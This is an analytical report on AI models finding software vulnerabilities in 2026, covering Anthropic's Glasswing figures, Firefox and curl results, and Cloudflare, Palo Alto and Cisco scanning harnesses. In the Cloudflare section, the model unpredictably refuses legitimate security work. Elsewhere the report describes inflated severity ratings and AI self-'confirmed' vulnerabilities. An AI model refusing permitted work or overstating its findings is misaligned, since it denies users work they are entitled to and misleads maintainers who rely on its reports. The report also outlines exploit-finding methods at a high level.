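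The May figure is a better guide than the November dashboard to how far a maintainer can trust the model's severity label. The November dashboard appears to restore the earlier result, with exact agreement on 88.0% of 1,868 findings. Of the findings that Claude rated critical or high, the firms placed 96% in one of those two categories. But this comparison includes only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and it puts serious flaws first, so a finding that a firm has downgraded is less likely to be included. This seems to have a large effect, since reviewers had already downgraded 493 real findings to medium or low by May, but the November comparison contains only 57 such cases.

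Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 of the 1,752 findings they assessed, or 62.4%, as serious flaws. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 findings to project that Mythos Preview had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code. This assumes that the 4,450 unassessed findings would be confirmed at the same rate. At half that rate, the total would be about 2,480. Removing duplicates at the rate found in the OSS Scanner test would reduce that to about 2,200. Some of the 1,094 confirmed flaws may be duplicates too.

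Maintainers' own ratings are lower still. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared ratings for the published findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Echo compared the model's ratings for 27 early CVEs with their later ratings and found that 14 differed. The model's rating was higher in 13 of those cases, and only one of its eight critical ratings stayed critical.

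One of those eight concerned Temporal Server, which companies use to run long automated jobs. According to Mythos Preview's report, an attacker could take control of other users' jobs. Temporal's maintainers scored the flaw a low 2.3 out of 10, because the attacker would already have to hold a privileged internal credential and could only affect jobs they knew about. For a flaw in MinIO, a storage system, the model's rating was critical, the outside firm's was high and the maintainers' was medium.

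Anthropic's explanation is that maintainers apply project-specific rules that the model does not have when it rates a flaw. That seems right for Temporal, where the severity depends on who can obtain the credential, and the source code alone may not be enough to determine that. A maintainer who fixes flaws in the order of the model's ratings will therefore often start with the wrong one.

### VulnCheck's count of 217 fixes

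On 9 November, the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck published a much harsher assessment, also by Garrity. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217 fixed flaws, only 15 more than in September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. Garrity calls this "a staggering failure".

The 217 comes from the disclosure ledger, a list that Anthropic publishes alongside the dashboard. Each entry begins as a hash of a document describing the flaw, like the ones Anthropic's team published in April. Anthropic adds the status and severity ratings after it sends the report, and names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier (2026) found the small number of patches "fishy" and objected to Anthropic's asking people to trust it. The ledger partly addresses these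 concerns, but until Anthropic reveals an entry's details, readers still have to take its word that the flaw is real.

Infosecurity Magazine (2026) gives Garrity's breakdown of the ledger's 7,349 entries. Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed, 4,866 as disclosed to the maintainer but not fixed, and 193 as not yet reported. Another 1,654 were duplicates and 419 were withdrawn. For many of the entries, the public can see little beyond a hash, a date, a status and severity ratings, although VulnCheck describes all 7,349 as "made public".

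Cornelißen compared the two records and found that the 217 flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger are a subset of the 629 that the dashboard counts as patched. The 629 include every reported flaw for which the maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied to the report. The two records evidently cover the same reports, since the ledger's fixed and disclosed entries total 5,083 and the dashboard counts 5,087 reports. About 412 flaws that Anthropic counts as patched must therefore still have another status in the ledger, nearly all of them "disclosed".

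A waiting period probably explains why some patches counted on the dashboard are missing from the ledger. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) quoted the policy in force in June, under which Anthropic generally waited 45 days after a patch before publishing full details. But the waiting period can't explain all of the missing patches. At the start of September, the dashboard had 421 patches and the ledger had 202. By November, the 45 days had passed for all 421, but the ledger had only 217. Anthropic seems to have been slow to update the ledger, and its glossary does not define the "fixed" status.

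The 15 new fixes therefore mostly reflect how Anthropic keeps its ledger. On the dashboard, patches rose by 208 over the same two months. Garrity's research also suggests that 217 is too low. He has traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic from public records, although some may fall outside the dashboard's scope.

Press coverage also contains errors. Infosecurity Magazine says the 217 are less than 0.5% of all findings, but the correct figure is 0.57%. It also describes the 5,276 entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawals as validated, although most of the reports had no outside check.

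Garrity's criticism of the duplicates also rests on a misreading. In its ledger, Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a finding that matches another of its own, and marks a finding as withdrawn if the issue was already known from elsewhere. Garrity took the rise in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600 in two months, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic held off reporting them. His September analysis is better evidence for that worry, because it found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

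In November, Anthropic lowered its count of reports because many of those it had sent described the same flaws as others. In October, it had said that it sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unchecked reports, but the November dashboard lists 3,225. The 1,654 duplicates in the ledger would account for almost all of the difference. If most of the duplicates were unchecked reports, about one in three unchecked reports described a flaw that another Anthropic report already covered.

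### Too few people

Anthropic attributes the backlog to a shortage of people, saying in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". The firms reviewed 4,476 findings between 22 May and 2 November, or about 27 a day, while the models added about 91 candidates a day. At their pace, the firms would need more than three years to review what was left in November, even if the models found nothing more. In June, Garrity estimated 2.4 years, based on the number of reports sent.

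More reviewers would help with only part of this, because there is also a shortage of people who know a particular program well enough to change it safely. By November, the firms had reviewed more than three times as many findings as they had by May, but the number of confirmed flaws they had not yet reported also more than tripled. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to design patches, and its policy is to agree on a pace before sending one project a large number of reports.

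Repairs can be quick when maintainers are available. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes eight flaws that the security firm reported privately to the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web traffic. The maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. Companies that scan their own code also avoid much of the delay. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanner, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks.

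Cornelißen attributes slow repairs mainly to poor checking before flaws are reported. His own AI-assisted search sent 15 projects 120 findings, each with a reproducible demonstration, and he says 80% now have a fix. The sample is small and self-reported, and he is promoting his own approach. He sent an average of eight findings per project and Anthropic sent seven and a half, so the number of reports per project does not explain the difference in fix rates. The quality of the reports might explain it, but so might the choice of projects or the time their maintainers had.

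### OSS Scanner

On 8 October, Anthropic opened the unchecked route to any established open-source project that applies and qualifies. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026) reports that maintainers who want to join OSS Scanner submit a configuration file and a test environment without internet access, and that Anthropic decides case by case, favouring software that matters to infrastructure and users' security. Anthropic had received 116 applications by the announcement.

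The service scans the whole project once and emails the maintainers a bundle of reports, each with an explanation, steps to reproduce the flaw and, where possible, a fix. Later scans look for new flaws and any the first scan missed. Maintainers can specify which inputs an attacker might control and how to rate severity, which should reduce mistakes like the one about Temporal. Because nobody has checked the findings, they have no mandatory 90-day deadline. If Anthropic later validates one, the 90 days may start when it tells the maintainers.

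Early users disagree about the quality of the reports. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, told Help Net Security that Anthropic's reports, including unchecked ones, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He particularly valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify those immediately. But VulnCheck reports that curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. The 97-finding test included only findings rated critical or high, so its single false alarm isn't a reliable guide to how many a project will receive.

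OSS Scanner sends findings to maintainers sooner but leaves them to check the findings themselves. Anthropic says the service is for teams that already keep up with verified serious reports and have time to investigate more. This is sensible, but it means the most overloaded projects, whose unpatched flaws may be the most worrying, have little reason to join.

### Grants and AI-written patches

AI companies have also funded help for maintainers. In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, partly to help maintainers cope with AI-generated reports. In the same announcement, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, warned that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem, and said he hoped the foundation's staff would help maintainers process reports. In August,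 according to TNW (2026), Anthropic put $35 million in credits into a Defender Advantage Fund. The fund's grants support patches for widely used projects, reusable methods for automating scans and patches, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack. The credits presumably pay for the use of Anthropic's models, so they are more useful to projects that have someone to direct the model.

The models can also write patches. Anthropic includes a candidate patch in its reports when its tools produce one, labels where it came from and offers to work on a final version with the maintainer. CNCF's *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), guidance from a foundation that hosts open-source cloud software, tells people who report flaws to have their model write an example fix and to test it. It adds that the maintainers' fix may look quite different because they know the code better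 and can direct a model more precisely.

Canonical, the company behind the Linux-based operating system Ubuntu, now ships security patches written by AI. Projects usually fix flaws in their latest versions, but stable releases of Ubuntu contain older ones, so someone has to adapt each fix to the old code, a task called backporting. It's FOSS's *Canonical is Now Shipping AI-Written Security Patches to Ubuntu Pro Users* (2026) reports that Canonical's output rose from roughly 1,400 fixes a quarter in early 2025 to about 3,100 by mid-2026, and that the company expects the number of CVEs (publicly catalogued security flaws) to grow about tenfold in 2027.

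Surge is a chain of AI agents that adapts existing security fixes to Ubuntu's packages. The first agents match each known vulnerability to the packages, fetch the original fix and try to reproduce the flaw in Ubuntu's version. Several competing models then each write a backport, and a separate panel of models has to agree on the best one. If the panel can't agree or its confidence is low, the case goes to a human engineer. Surge then builds the chosen patch and runs the same automated tests as for any other Ubuntu package. Agreement among the models is weaker evidence that a patch is correct if they tend to miss the same errors, so much depends on the automated tests.

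Help Net Security's *Ubuntu AI security patches are here, if you're willing to test them* (2026) explains that Canonical releases AI security patches through the optional Edge archive before its engineers have finished reviewing and testing them. Customers who turn on the archive are protected sooner but have to decide for themselves whether a patch is safe to run. This can be a reasonable trade for publicly known flaws, since attackers can study them too. Everyone else still gets patches that people have validated. Surge does not cover the kernel or flaws that the original project has yet to fix.

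## Firefox and curl: what two projects made of the reports

Most of the assessments so far came from Anthropic or from firms it pays. The developers of two heavily tested programs, the browser Firefox and the file-transfer tool curl, have published their own, and they disagree sharply about Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla announced in *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that it had fixed 271 vulnerabilities the model had found in Firefox, and that defenders finally had a chance to win. Other programs use curl to transfer data over the internet, and it has tens of billions of installations. Daniel Stenberg, who leads its development, wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the model had reported five vulnerabilities, that his team had accepted one, and that the hype was "primarily marketing".

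### The first 112 reports to Mozilla

Mozilla's first batch of reports came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team began with the JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from websites. Within 20 minutes the model reported a use-after-free, a flaw in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up. An attacker may be able to fill that memory with their own data. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed the flaw before the team reported it. By then the model had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser.

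Mozilla asked Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk, even crashes that might not matter for security. Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and sent 112 reports. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, 22 of them received CVEs, 14 with high severity, and the other 90 were ordinary bugs. Some of the lesser findings were failures of assertions, the internal checks that stop a program when something looks wrong. Fuzzers find such failures too, but the model also found kinds of logic errors that fuzzers had missed.

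All the reports described real problems, but only one in five described a vulnerability. This did little harm, because Mozilla had asked for the doubtful cases and the reports included small tests that let Mozilla's engineers reproduce each problem quickly.

### Mozilla's own search

Mozilla had earlier used GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read risky code and report possible flaws, but too many of the reports were wrong. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the improvement since then to better models and to harnesses that let a model test its guesses by running the program.

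After fixing Anthropic's first reports, Mozilla's engineers built such a harness on top of their fuzzing system. They started small, with Opus 4.6, and watched it work to adjust the instructions. Then they ran many copies in parallel on temporary virtual machines, each searching one file. They kept the core instruction simple, telling the model that there was a bug in this part of the code and asking it to find the bug and build a test case. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) reports that its team found dozens more vulnerabilities after Anthropic's first batch.

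The engineers first looked for sandbox escapes. Firefox runs each website in an isolated process with few rights, so an attacker who takes over that process still has to break out of it. The model could treat that process as already taken over and rewrite the code inside it, but the attack had to work against the unmodified code outside. Fuzzers are known to be bad at finding such escapes.

Techzine's *Mozilla: AI-powered bug detection produces very few false positives* describes checks much like Anthropic's. Special builds of Firefox detected memory errors, and a second model graded each report before any engineer spent time on it. Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, told Ars Technica that this left virtually no false positives. His claim is plausible for memory errors, but the figure of 271 can't confirm it because that figure includes only flaws that passed the checks and were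 fixed.

The harness was only part of the work, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Once the process was in place, the team could easily swap in a new model, which is how it got results from Mythos Preview quickly.

### How serious the 271 flaws were

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw. Moderate flaws would be just as bad but require the victim to take unusual steps, and low ones cause little more than annoyance. Mozilla uses "critical" for flaws that are technically the same as high ones but are already public or in use by attackers.

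A high rating does not show that anyone could take over a computer, because Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to test this. If a crash shows a use-after-free or similar memory error, Mozilla assumes that someone could exploit the flaw with enough effort. This avoids dismissing dangerous flaws and leaves more time for repairs. But a real attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get through Firefox's layers of protection, so the 180 do not amount to 180 ways to break into a computer.

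Mozilla published 12 of its bug reports early to show what the models had found, and says it chose them somewhat arbitrarily. In one, a web page overflows a 16-bit number by adding more than 65,535 rows to a table, a flaw much like the one in FFmpeg's slice counter. Another flaw was 20 years old.

Some outside researchers had escaped the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla responded by making these templates unchangeable by default. It found in its logs that the models had tried this route many times and failed, so one design change had blocked a whole family of attacks.

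In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview found 271 of them, outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found the remaining 111 internally. About a third of those 111 also came from Mythos Preview but were fixed in other releases, a third came from other models, and a third came from older methods such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview therefore accounts for roughly 308 of the 423, or 73%. The older methods alone found about 37, more than the total for a typical month of 2025, so part of the rise may be due to the team working harder.

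### Firefox after the April sweep

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote in Mozilla's April announcement that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could now find them all. He told Wired that, as far as Mozilla could tell, the new tools covered "the full space" of bugs that cause vulnerabilities (Jacobs, *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*). Holley reasoned that Mythos Preview could find every kind of flaw that people can, and that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it did. If so, attackers would no longer gain much by spending months on a single flaw.

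However, a model that can find every kind of flaw may still miss many individual flaws. Mozilla's engineers were more cautious in May, writing that they had not yet found all the hidden bugs. The Hacker News' *Firefox, Chrome, Adobe, and VMware Updates Fix Multiple Critical Security Flaws* (2026) reports that in July Mozilla fixed two critical flaws whose exploit code was already public, although it knew of no attacks. Either these flaws remained after the April sweep or they entered the code later.

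Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 more vulnerabilities. Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026) lists 108 as high severity, 52 as moderate and 7 as low. Mozilla's own team reported 102 of the 167, OpenAI 41 and independent researchers 24.

In November, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber, a model it had trained for security work, had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high-severity. They probably overlap with the 41 in Firefox 159. Grinstead confirms in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) that the model found unknown high-severity flaws even after Mozilla had used several generations of frontier models to harden the browser. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber, New AI Model Designed To Detect Software Vulnerabilities* adds that the model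 showed 30 known Firefox issues to be more severe than people had thought.

Comparing Firefox releases by CVE count would be misleading. Mozilla used to group memory errors found by its own team under shared CVEs, and three CVEs in Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs. It now publishes a separate entry for each bug. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security.

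Mozilla's monthly figures count individual bugs, though, so they allow a rough comparison. Firefox 159 came out only two weeks after the previous version, yet it fixed more than five times as many security bugs as Mozilla fixed in a typical month of 2025. Many of these flaws may have been there for years, so the increase doesn't mean that Firefox has become less safe. Holley may be right that the supply of flaws is finite, but half a year after the April sweep it was clearly not close to running out.

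### The May scan of curl

Stenberg never used Mythos Preview himself. The Linux Foundation's Alpha-Omega project had offered him access, but it was delayed, and someone who already had access ran a scan for him instead. The report, dated 6 May, covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg found that word amusing, since only the AI had confirmed them.

After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one of the five reported vulnerabilities as a low-severity vulnerability and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions. The report also included about 20 bugs not labelled as vulnerabilities. Stenberg thought these were very well explained, with barely any false positives.

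He concluded that Mythos Preview was at most slightly better than earlier AI tools, though he allowed that it might do better on other code. He objected to the publicity for the model, but he considers AI tools in general far better than traditional code analysers at finding security flaws.

The list may be short partly because three AI tools, from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI, had already examined curl. In the previous eight to ten months, they had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, including probably a dozen or more CVEs, so the easier flaws were gone.

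Yet curl still had many vulnerabilities left. The project had published 188 CVEs by the time of the scan. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) puts the total at 215 with release 8.22.0 and announces 22 more for October's release, including only the third high-severity flaw since 2021. That makes 49 more vulnerabilities in about five months. Some may have been in newer code or already awaiting publication in May, but the scan probably missed most of them. Its single finding was therefore weak evidence that curl had few vulnerabilities left. It was also weak evidence of the limits of the model's abilities, since it came from one scan by one person.

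### The November scan of curl

In October, the curl project signed up for OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service. On 5 November it received an email reporting 45 vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low, along with 23 ordinary bugs that the maintainers have yet to analyse. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the final verdict on the 45, which replaces the partial count of 34 that VulnCheck cited. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, including the one the service had rated medium. They judged 36 to be "just bugs" and three not to be bugs at all. The remaining report was completely wrong, because it had the problem backwards and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it described.

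Of the 45 vulnerabilities the scan claimed, 5 (11%) were real vulnerabilities, while 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified something that needed fixing. The same two measures give very different results for the other batches.

| Batch | Reports | Real problems in the code | Vulnerabilities, according to the project | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, Opus 4.6 | 112 | 112 (100%) | 22 (20%) | 14 |
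| curl, May | 5 | 2 (40%) | 1 (20%) | 0 |
| curl, November | 45 | 41 (91%) | 5 (11%) | 0 |

The Firefox percentages should be interpreted differently because Anthropic had not claimed that all 112 Firefox reports were vulnerabilities, as it had for the 45 curl reports. The 91% figure is relevant to a maintainer who wants better code, but the 11% figure matters more to one who has to decide what to fix before an attacker finds it.

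Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they label far too many bugs as vulnerabilities. In this batch, 80% of the reported vulnerabilities turned out to be just bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received earlier in 2026.

He also complains that AI-written reports are far too long, even for simple issues, and says people still write much better ones. Many reports came with a proposed patch. A few patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix. Eleven of the 41 problems were still open when he wrote.

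### When a bug counts as a vulnerability

A bug is any mistake that makes a program misbehave, but it is a vulnerability only if an attacker could use it. If curl crashes whenever a program sets three of curl's options in a nonsensical order, the programmer will see the crash at once and an outsider can't set the options, so the bug isn't a vulnerability. Stenberg says AI models now produce many reports of this kind, which involve combinations that no real application is likely to use and rarely match anything a user has run into.

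Classifying a bug as a vulnerability creates more work. Besides fixing it, maintainers have to obtain a CVE, work out which versions the flaw affects and write an advisory, and then everyone who uses curl has to respond. Maintainers can't avoid this by ignoring minor vulnerabilities, because the CVE system has an appeals process and someone else could assign a CVE.

The curl project has therefore gradually raised its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities, and now classes more far-fetched cases as bugs. The 11% partly reflects this stricter standard, and more of the same 45 reports would probably have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

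To cope, the maintainers also accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Since 26 October they have asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that more people can help assess them. Stenberg acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly more time to use such flaws. If OSS Scanner's findings remain this trivial, he may reconsider taking part.

### Why the results differ

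Firefox is a much bigger target than curl. It has decades of C++ code and runs programs sent by any website a user visits, while curl has 176,000 lines of C and mostly carries out requests from the application using it. The flaws also differ in kind. Of the 167 vulnerabilities in Firefox 159, 97 were use-after-free errors. The curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 from all sources, at most six of them from the two scans described here. Stenberg attributes only 14 of the 81 to mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. Because so few of curl's flaws are memory errors, automatic checks settle fewer cases there than in Firefox, and people have to judge more of them.

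Earlier AI scanning only partly explains the difference between the two projects. It had removed many easy flaws from curl before May, but Firefox had also been through several rounds of scanning by the time GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more flaws.

Who ran the model probably mattered more. Mozilla's engineers spent months adapting their harness, with constant feedback from the colleagues who had to fix the flaws. The curl maintainers, by contrast, received finished lists from outsiders. The November reports came with test cases, so the main thing missing was knowledge of how people use curl.

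Finally, Mozilla assumes that a memory error is exploitable unless there is reason to think otherwise, while Stenberg wants to see how a flaw could hurt real users. By curl's standard, some of Mozilla's 271 flaws would probably count as ordinary bugs. Each policy makes sense for its project. Firefox encounters hostile web pages every day and updates itself automatically, whereas companies respond to a curl advisory by searching for curl in products that other people built.

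## Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare scan their own products

Mozilla did better than curl partly because the people who ran the model also knew the code and could fix it. Companies that search their own products for flaws have the same advantage. Palo Alto Networks, which sells firewalls and other security products, and Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for millions of internet applications, both searched their own code with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Most of that code is closed, unlike Firefox's, so outsiders can't check how the companies arrived at their figures or count the flaws they have found but not yet fixed.

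### 75 issues in more than 130 products

Palo Alto Networks began testing Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Project Glasswing started. It also used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's model for security work. On 13 May, it published the results of its first full scan of more than 130 products. Its *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) lists 26 CVEs covering 75 issues, compared with fewer than five CVEs in a typical month. For the first time, AI models had found most of the flaws in a monthly release. The company knew of no attacks using any of these flaws.

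The number of CVEs rose more than fivefold. Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* instead compares the 75 issues with a usual 5 to 10 vulnerabilities a month. The fivefold figure is safer because Axios may be comparing issues with CVEs, and one CVE can cover several issues.

Palo Alto Networks' *Frontier AIモデル活用による脆弱性対応プロセス* (2026), a notice for Japanese customers, says to expect a similar number of advisories each month, even though a first scan also picks up flaws that have accumulated over years. Of the 24 advisories it lists for May, 3 are high severity, 20 medium and 1 low. None is critical, although AhnLab's *Palo Alto Networks Family May 2026 Security Update Advisory* (2026) gives one of the flaws a severity score of 9.2 out of 10. That flaw could let an attacker bypass the login of PAN-OS, the operating system of the company's firewalls, if a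 certain login service was switched on.

Lee Klarich, Palo Alto Networks' chief product officer, told Axios that some of the flaws would not have been worth disclosing on their own but were serious in combination. The models were good at working out an application's logic and linking such flaws into an attack. In internal tests, they produced working exploits more than 70% of the time, though Axios doesn't give the number of attempts.

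A week before Palo Alto Networks published its results, CISA added another PAN-OS flaw, CVE-2026-0300, to its list of vulnerabilities used in attacks. According to *Netlogon and DNS Client RCEs lead May Patch Tuesday*, a security newsletter from ENKVA, the flaw let attackers run code on a firewall without logging in. The company's account of the scan doesn't mention this flaw, so outsiders can't tell whether the models had found it too. The 75 fixed issues also don't show how many flaws the scan missed.

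### How context reduces false alarms

Klarich said that roughly 30% of the findings were false positives on average. If that average applied to the whole scan, the 75 real issues would have come with about 32 false alarms, few enough for a large company to check.

The rate varied widely with the information the researchers gave the models. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* adds that the rate fell as the company "trained" the model on the environment it was searching. This training probably meant supplying information with each task, since the company's harness gives the models threat intelligence, background on the product and limits on what they may do. Klarich said his team spent "a tremendous amount of time" building the harness.

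Suppose a model reads a function that copies a user name without checking its length. If it sees only that function, it is right to suspect a flaw. But if another part of the product has already rejected every name over 20 characters, no attacker can trigger the flaw, and a model that knows about the earlier check can drop the finding. However, if that check has a gap and the model has been told to trust it, the model may dismiss a real flaw, so a falling false positive rate isn't necessarily an improvement.

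Palo Alto Networks has not published the rates before and after it added context, so the size of the effect is unknown. It has begun rescanning its products using what it learned, which could provide that comparison. The company also recommends using several models, because even similarly capable ones find different flaws.

### Three weeks of AI against a year of testing

Palo Alto Networks' *A New Era of Security* (2026), published six days before the scan results, reports that three weeks of work with the models achieved as much as a year of penetration testing by hand, and covered more ground. It doesn't specify how many flaws either method found, how many people worked on each, or whether the three weeks include building the harness. The company launched a paid service, Frontier AI Defense, in the same post.

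The scan results loosely support this. The company normally finds 5 to 10 vulnerabilities a month, or 60 to 120 a year, and 75 is within that range. The CVE count is weaker support, because at five a month, 26 CVEs are only about five months' worth. They would be a full year's worth only if the usual number were close to two a month.

Neither calculation really tests the claim, so it remains the company's impression of the models. The usual monthly numbers don't show which flaws came from penetration testers, and the company had been using the models for five weeks when it published. Penetration testers also attack running systems, where they can find weak passwords and faulty settings that don't appear in source code. A proper test would involve using both methods on the same products and reporting the staff hours, the flaws each method found and the flaws found by both.

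### What Mythos Preview did badly at Cloudflare

Cloudflare ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its code repositories, including code for the systems that carry its customers' traffic and for the open-source projects it depends on. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) describes the work in detail but doesn't give the number of flaws found. Anthropic reported in May that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical in severity. Anthropic also said that Cloudflare's team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers, but neither company published the rate.

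When Cloudflare first tried AI for this work in 2025, it pointed an ordinary coding agent at a repository and asked it to find vulnerabilities. A coding agent follows one idea at a time, which suits building a feature but not searching a large program. It also has a limited context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. When the window fills up, the software compresses the earlier material and may lose findings. Cloudflare estimates that one session usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of a 100,000-line repository.

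Models asked to find bugs will report some even if the code has none. Most reports include hedges like "possibly", and someone has to spend time dismissing them. Cloudflare saw more false alarms in languages that allow memory errors, such as C and C++. Mythos Preview hedged less than earlier models and gave clearer steps for reproducing a flaw, often with a working demonstration.

The version of the model that Cloudflare used lacked the extra safeguards of Anthropic's public models, but it still refused legitimate work at times, and did so unpredictably. It declined to examine one project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment, although the code was the same. In another case it confirmed several serious memory errors but would not write an exploit to demonstrate them. A tester who doesn't notice such refusals may think the model searched code it never examined.

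### The eight stages of Cloudflare's harness

Cloudflare divided the search for flaws into small tasks. In the first stage, recon, an agent reads the repository and writes a guide to how the program is built and where data from outsiders enters it. The agent also creates a queue of tasks, each pairing one type of attack with one part of the code. In the hunt stage, about fifty agents work through the queue at the same time, compiling and running small programs to test suspected flaws.

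In the validate stage, another agent with different instructions tries to disprove each finding. It can't report flaws of its own. Cloudflare found this much more effective than telling a single agent to be careful. The gapfill stage then sends lightly searched areas back to the queue, because the model tends to return to types of attack that have already worked. The dedupe stage merges findings with the same cause.

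Cloudflare considers the next stage, trace, the most important. If a shared library contains a flaw, the harness starts one agent for each program that uses the library. Each agent checks whether an attacker's data can reach the flaw through that program. In the feedback stage, every route that an attacker could use becomes a new task for the hunters. The report stage puts the results in a fixed format that other software can search.

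Tracing helps establish whether an attacker could exploit a flaw, which was unclear in so many of curl's reports. Cloudflare can do this much more easily than curl's maintainers because it can examine the programs that use its shared code, while curl runs inside many products its maintainers have never seen.

Cloudflare also tried other frontier models in this harness. They found quite a few of the same bugs as Mythos Preview, but usually stopped before combining them into a working attack, which Mythos Preview could do. This is a better comparison than most because the harness stayed the same, and it agrees with the earlier evidence that Mythos Preview's main advantage is in exploiting flaws. But without counts for each model, the size of that advantage is unclear.

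The model was less reliable at repairs. When Cloudflare let it write patches, a few fixed the original bug but broke something else the code depended on. This is one reason the company warns against the two-hour patching targets that some security teams have adopted. If the tests for such side effects take a day, a team can meet the target only by skipping them. Cloudflare sensibly recommends putting defences, which it also sells, in front of applications and designing software so that one flaw does less damage.

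### Cisco's published design for checking claims

Cisco, a network equipment maker and another Glasswing partner, published a specification that other companies can use to build such a harness. *Announcing Foundry Security Spec* explains that Cisco's own code would be of little use to others because it depends on the company's internal systems. The specification instead describes eight core roles for AI agents, about 130 requirements with a reason for each, and eleven rules, each based on a failure in Cisco's own system.

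The design assumes that nobody should trust a model's claims until they have been checked. According to Axios, the specification describes such claims as fluent and plausible but "wrong at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless". Cisco got better results by requiring "checkable" claims and having the system verify them than by telling the models to be more careful. For example, "This function looks unsafe" is hard to check, but someone can test the claim "This 300-byte message makes the program write past the end of its memory" by sending the message.

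Much of Cisco's approach resembles Cloudflare's, but Cisco also requires a record of each finding from detection to publication, so an auditor can see how it was confirmed. Cisco assumes a model will at some point ignore its instructions, so the system itself enforces the safety limits.

Cisco's design also ends a search only when it has covered the percentage of code set by the operator and further searching yields too little for its cost. This is the kind of stopping rule David and Gervais asked for, but a model can still miss flaws in code that counts as covered.

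Finally, the design reuses past discoveries. One set of agents checks every function against written rules for known kinds of mistakes, while others explore freely. If the exploring agents find a flaw that no rule would have caught, Cisco adds a rule. AI coding assistants can follow the same rules, which may stop programmers from repeating the mistake.

Cisco says it used the design to scan 1.8 billion lines of its own code in eight weeks, with a false positive rate of under 3%. It tested the design with six frontier models. It estimates that the work would have taken its research team eight years. At that pace, the team would cover about 900,000 lines per working day, or 9,000 per person if it had 100 people, so the estimate can't assume that they would read the code closely. Cisco doesn't say how many vulnerabilities it found.

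Cisco's 3% and Palo Alto Networks' 30% may not measure the same thing. AI and people check each Cisco finding before it reaches the company's engineers, so the 3% may apply to the findings that remain after that check, while the 30% seems to apply to what the models reported. Cisco credits its results partly to the test systems, research notes and priorities that its security experts built into the harness. This supports Palo Alto Networks' point about context, but Cisco hasn't published results without that information either.

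### Microsoft's record months

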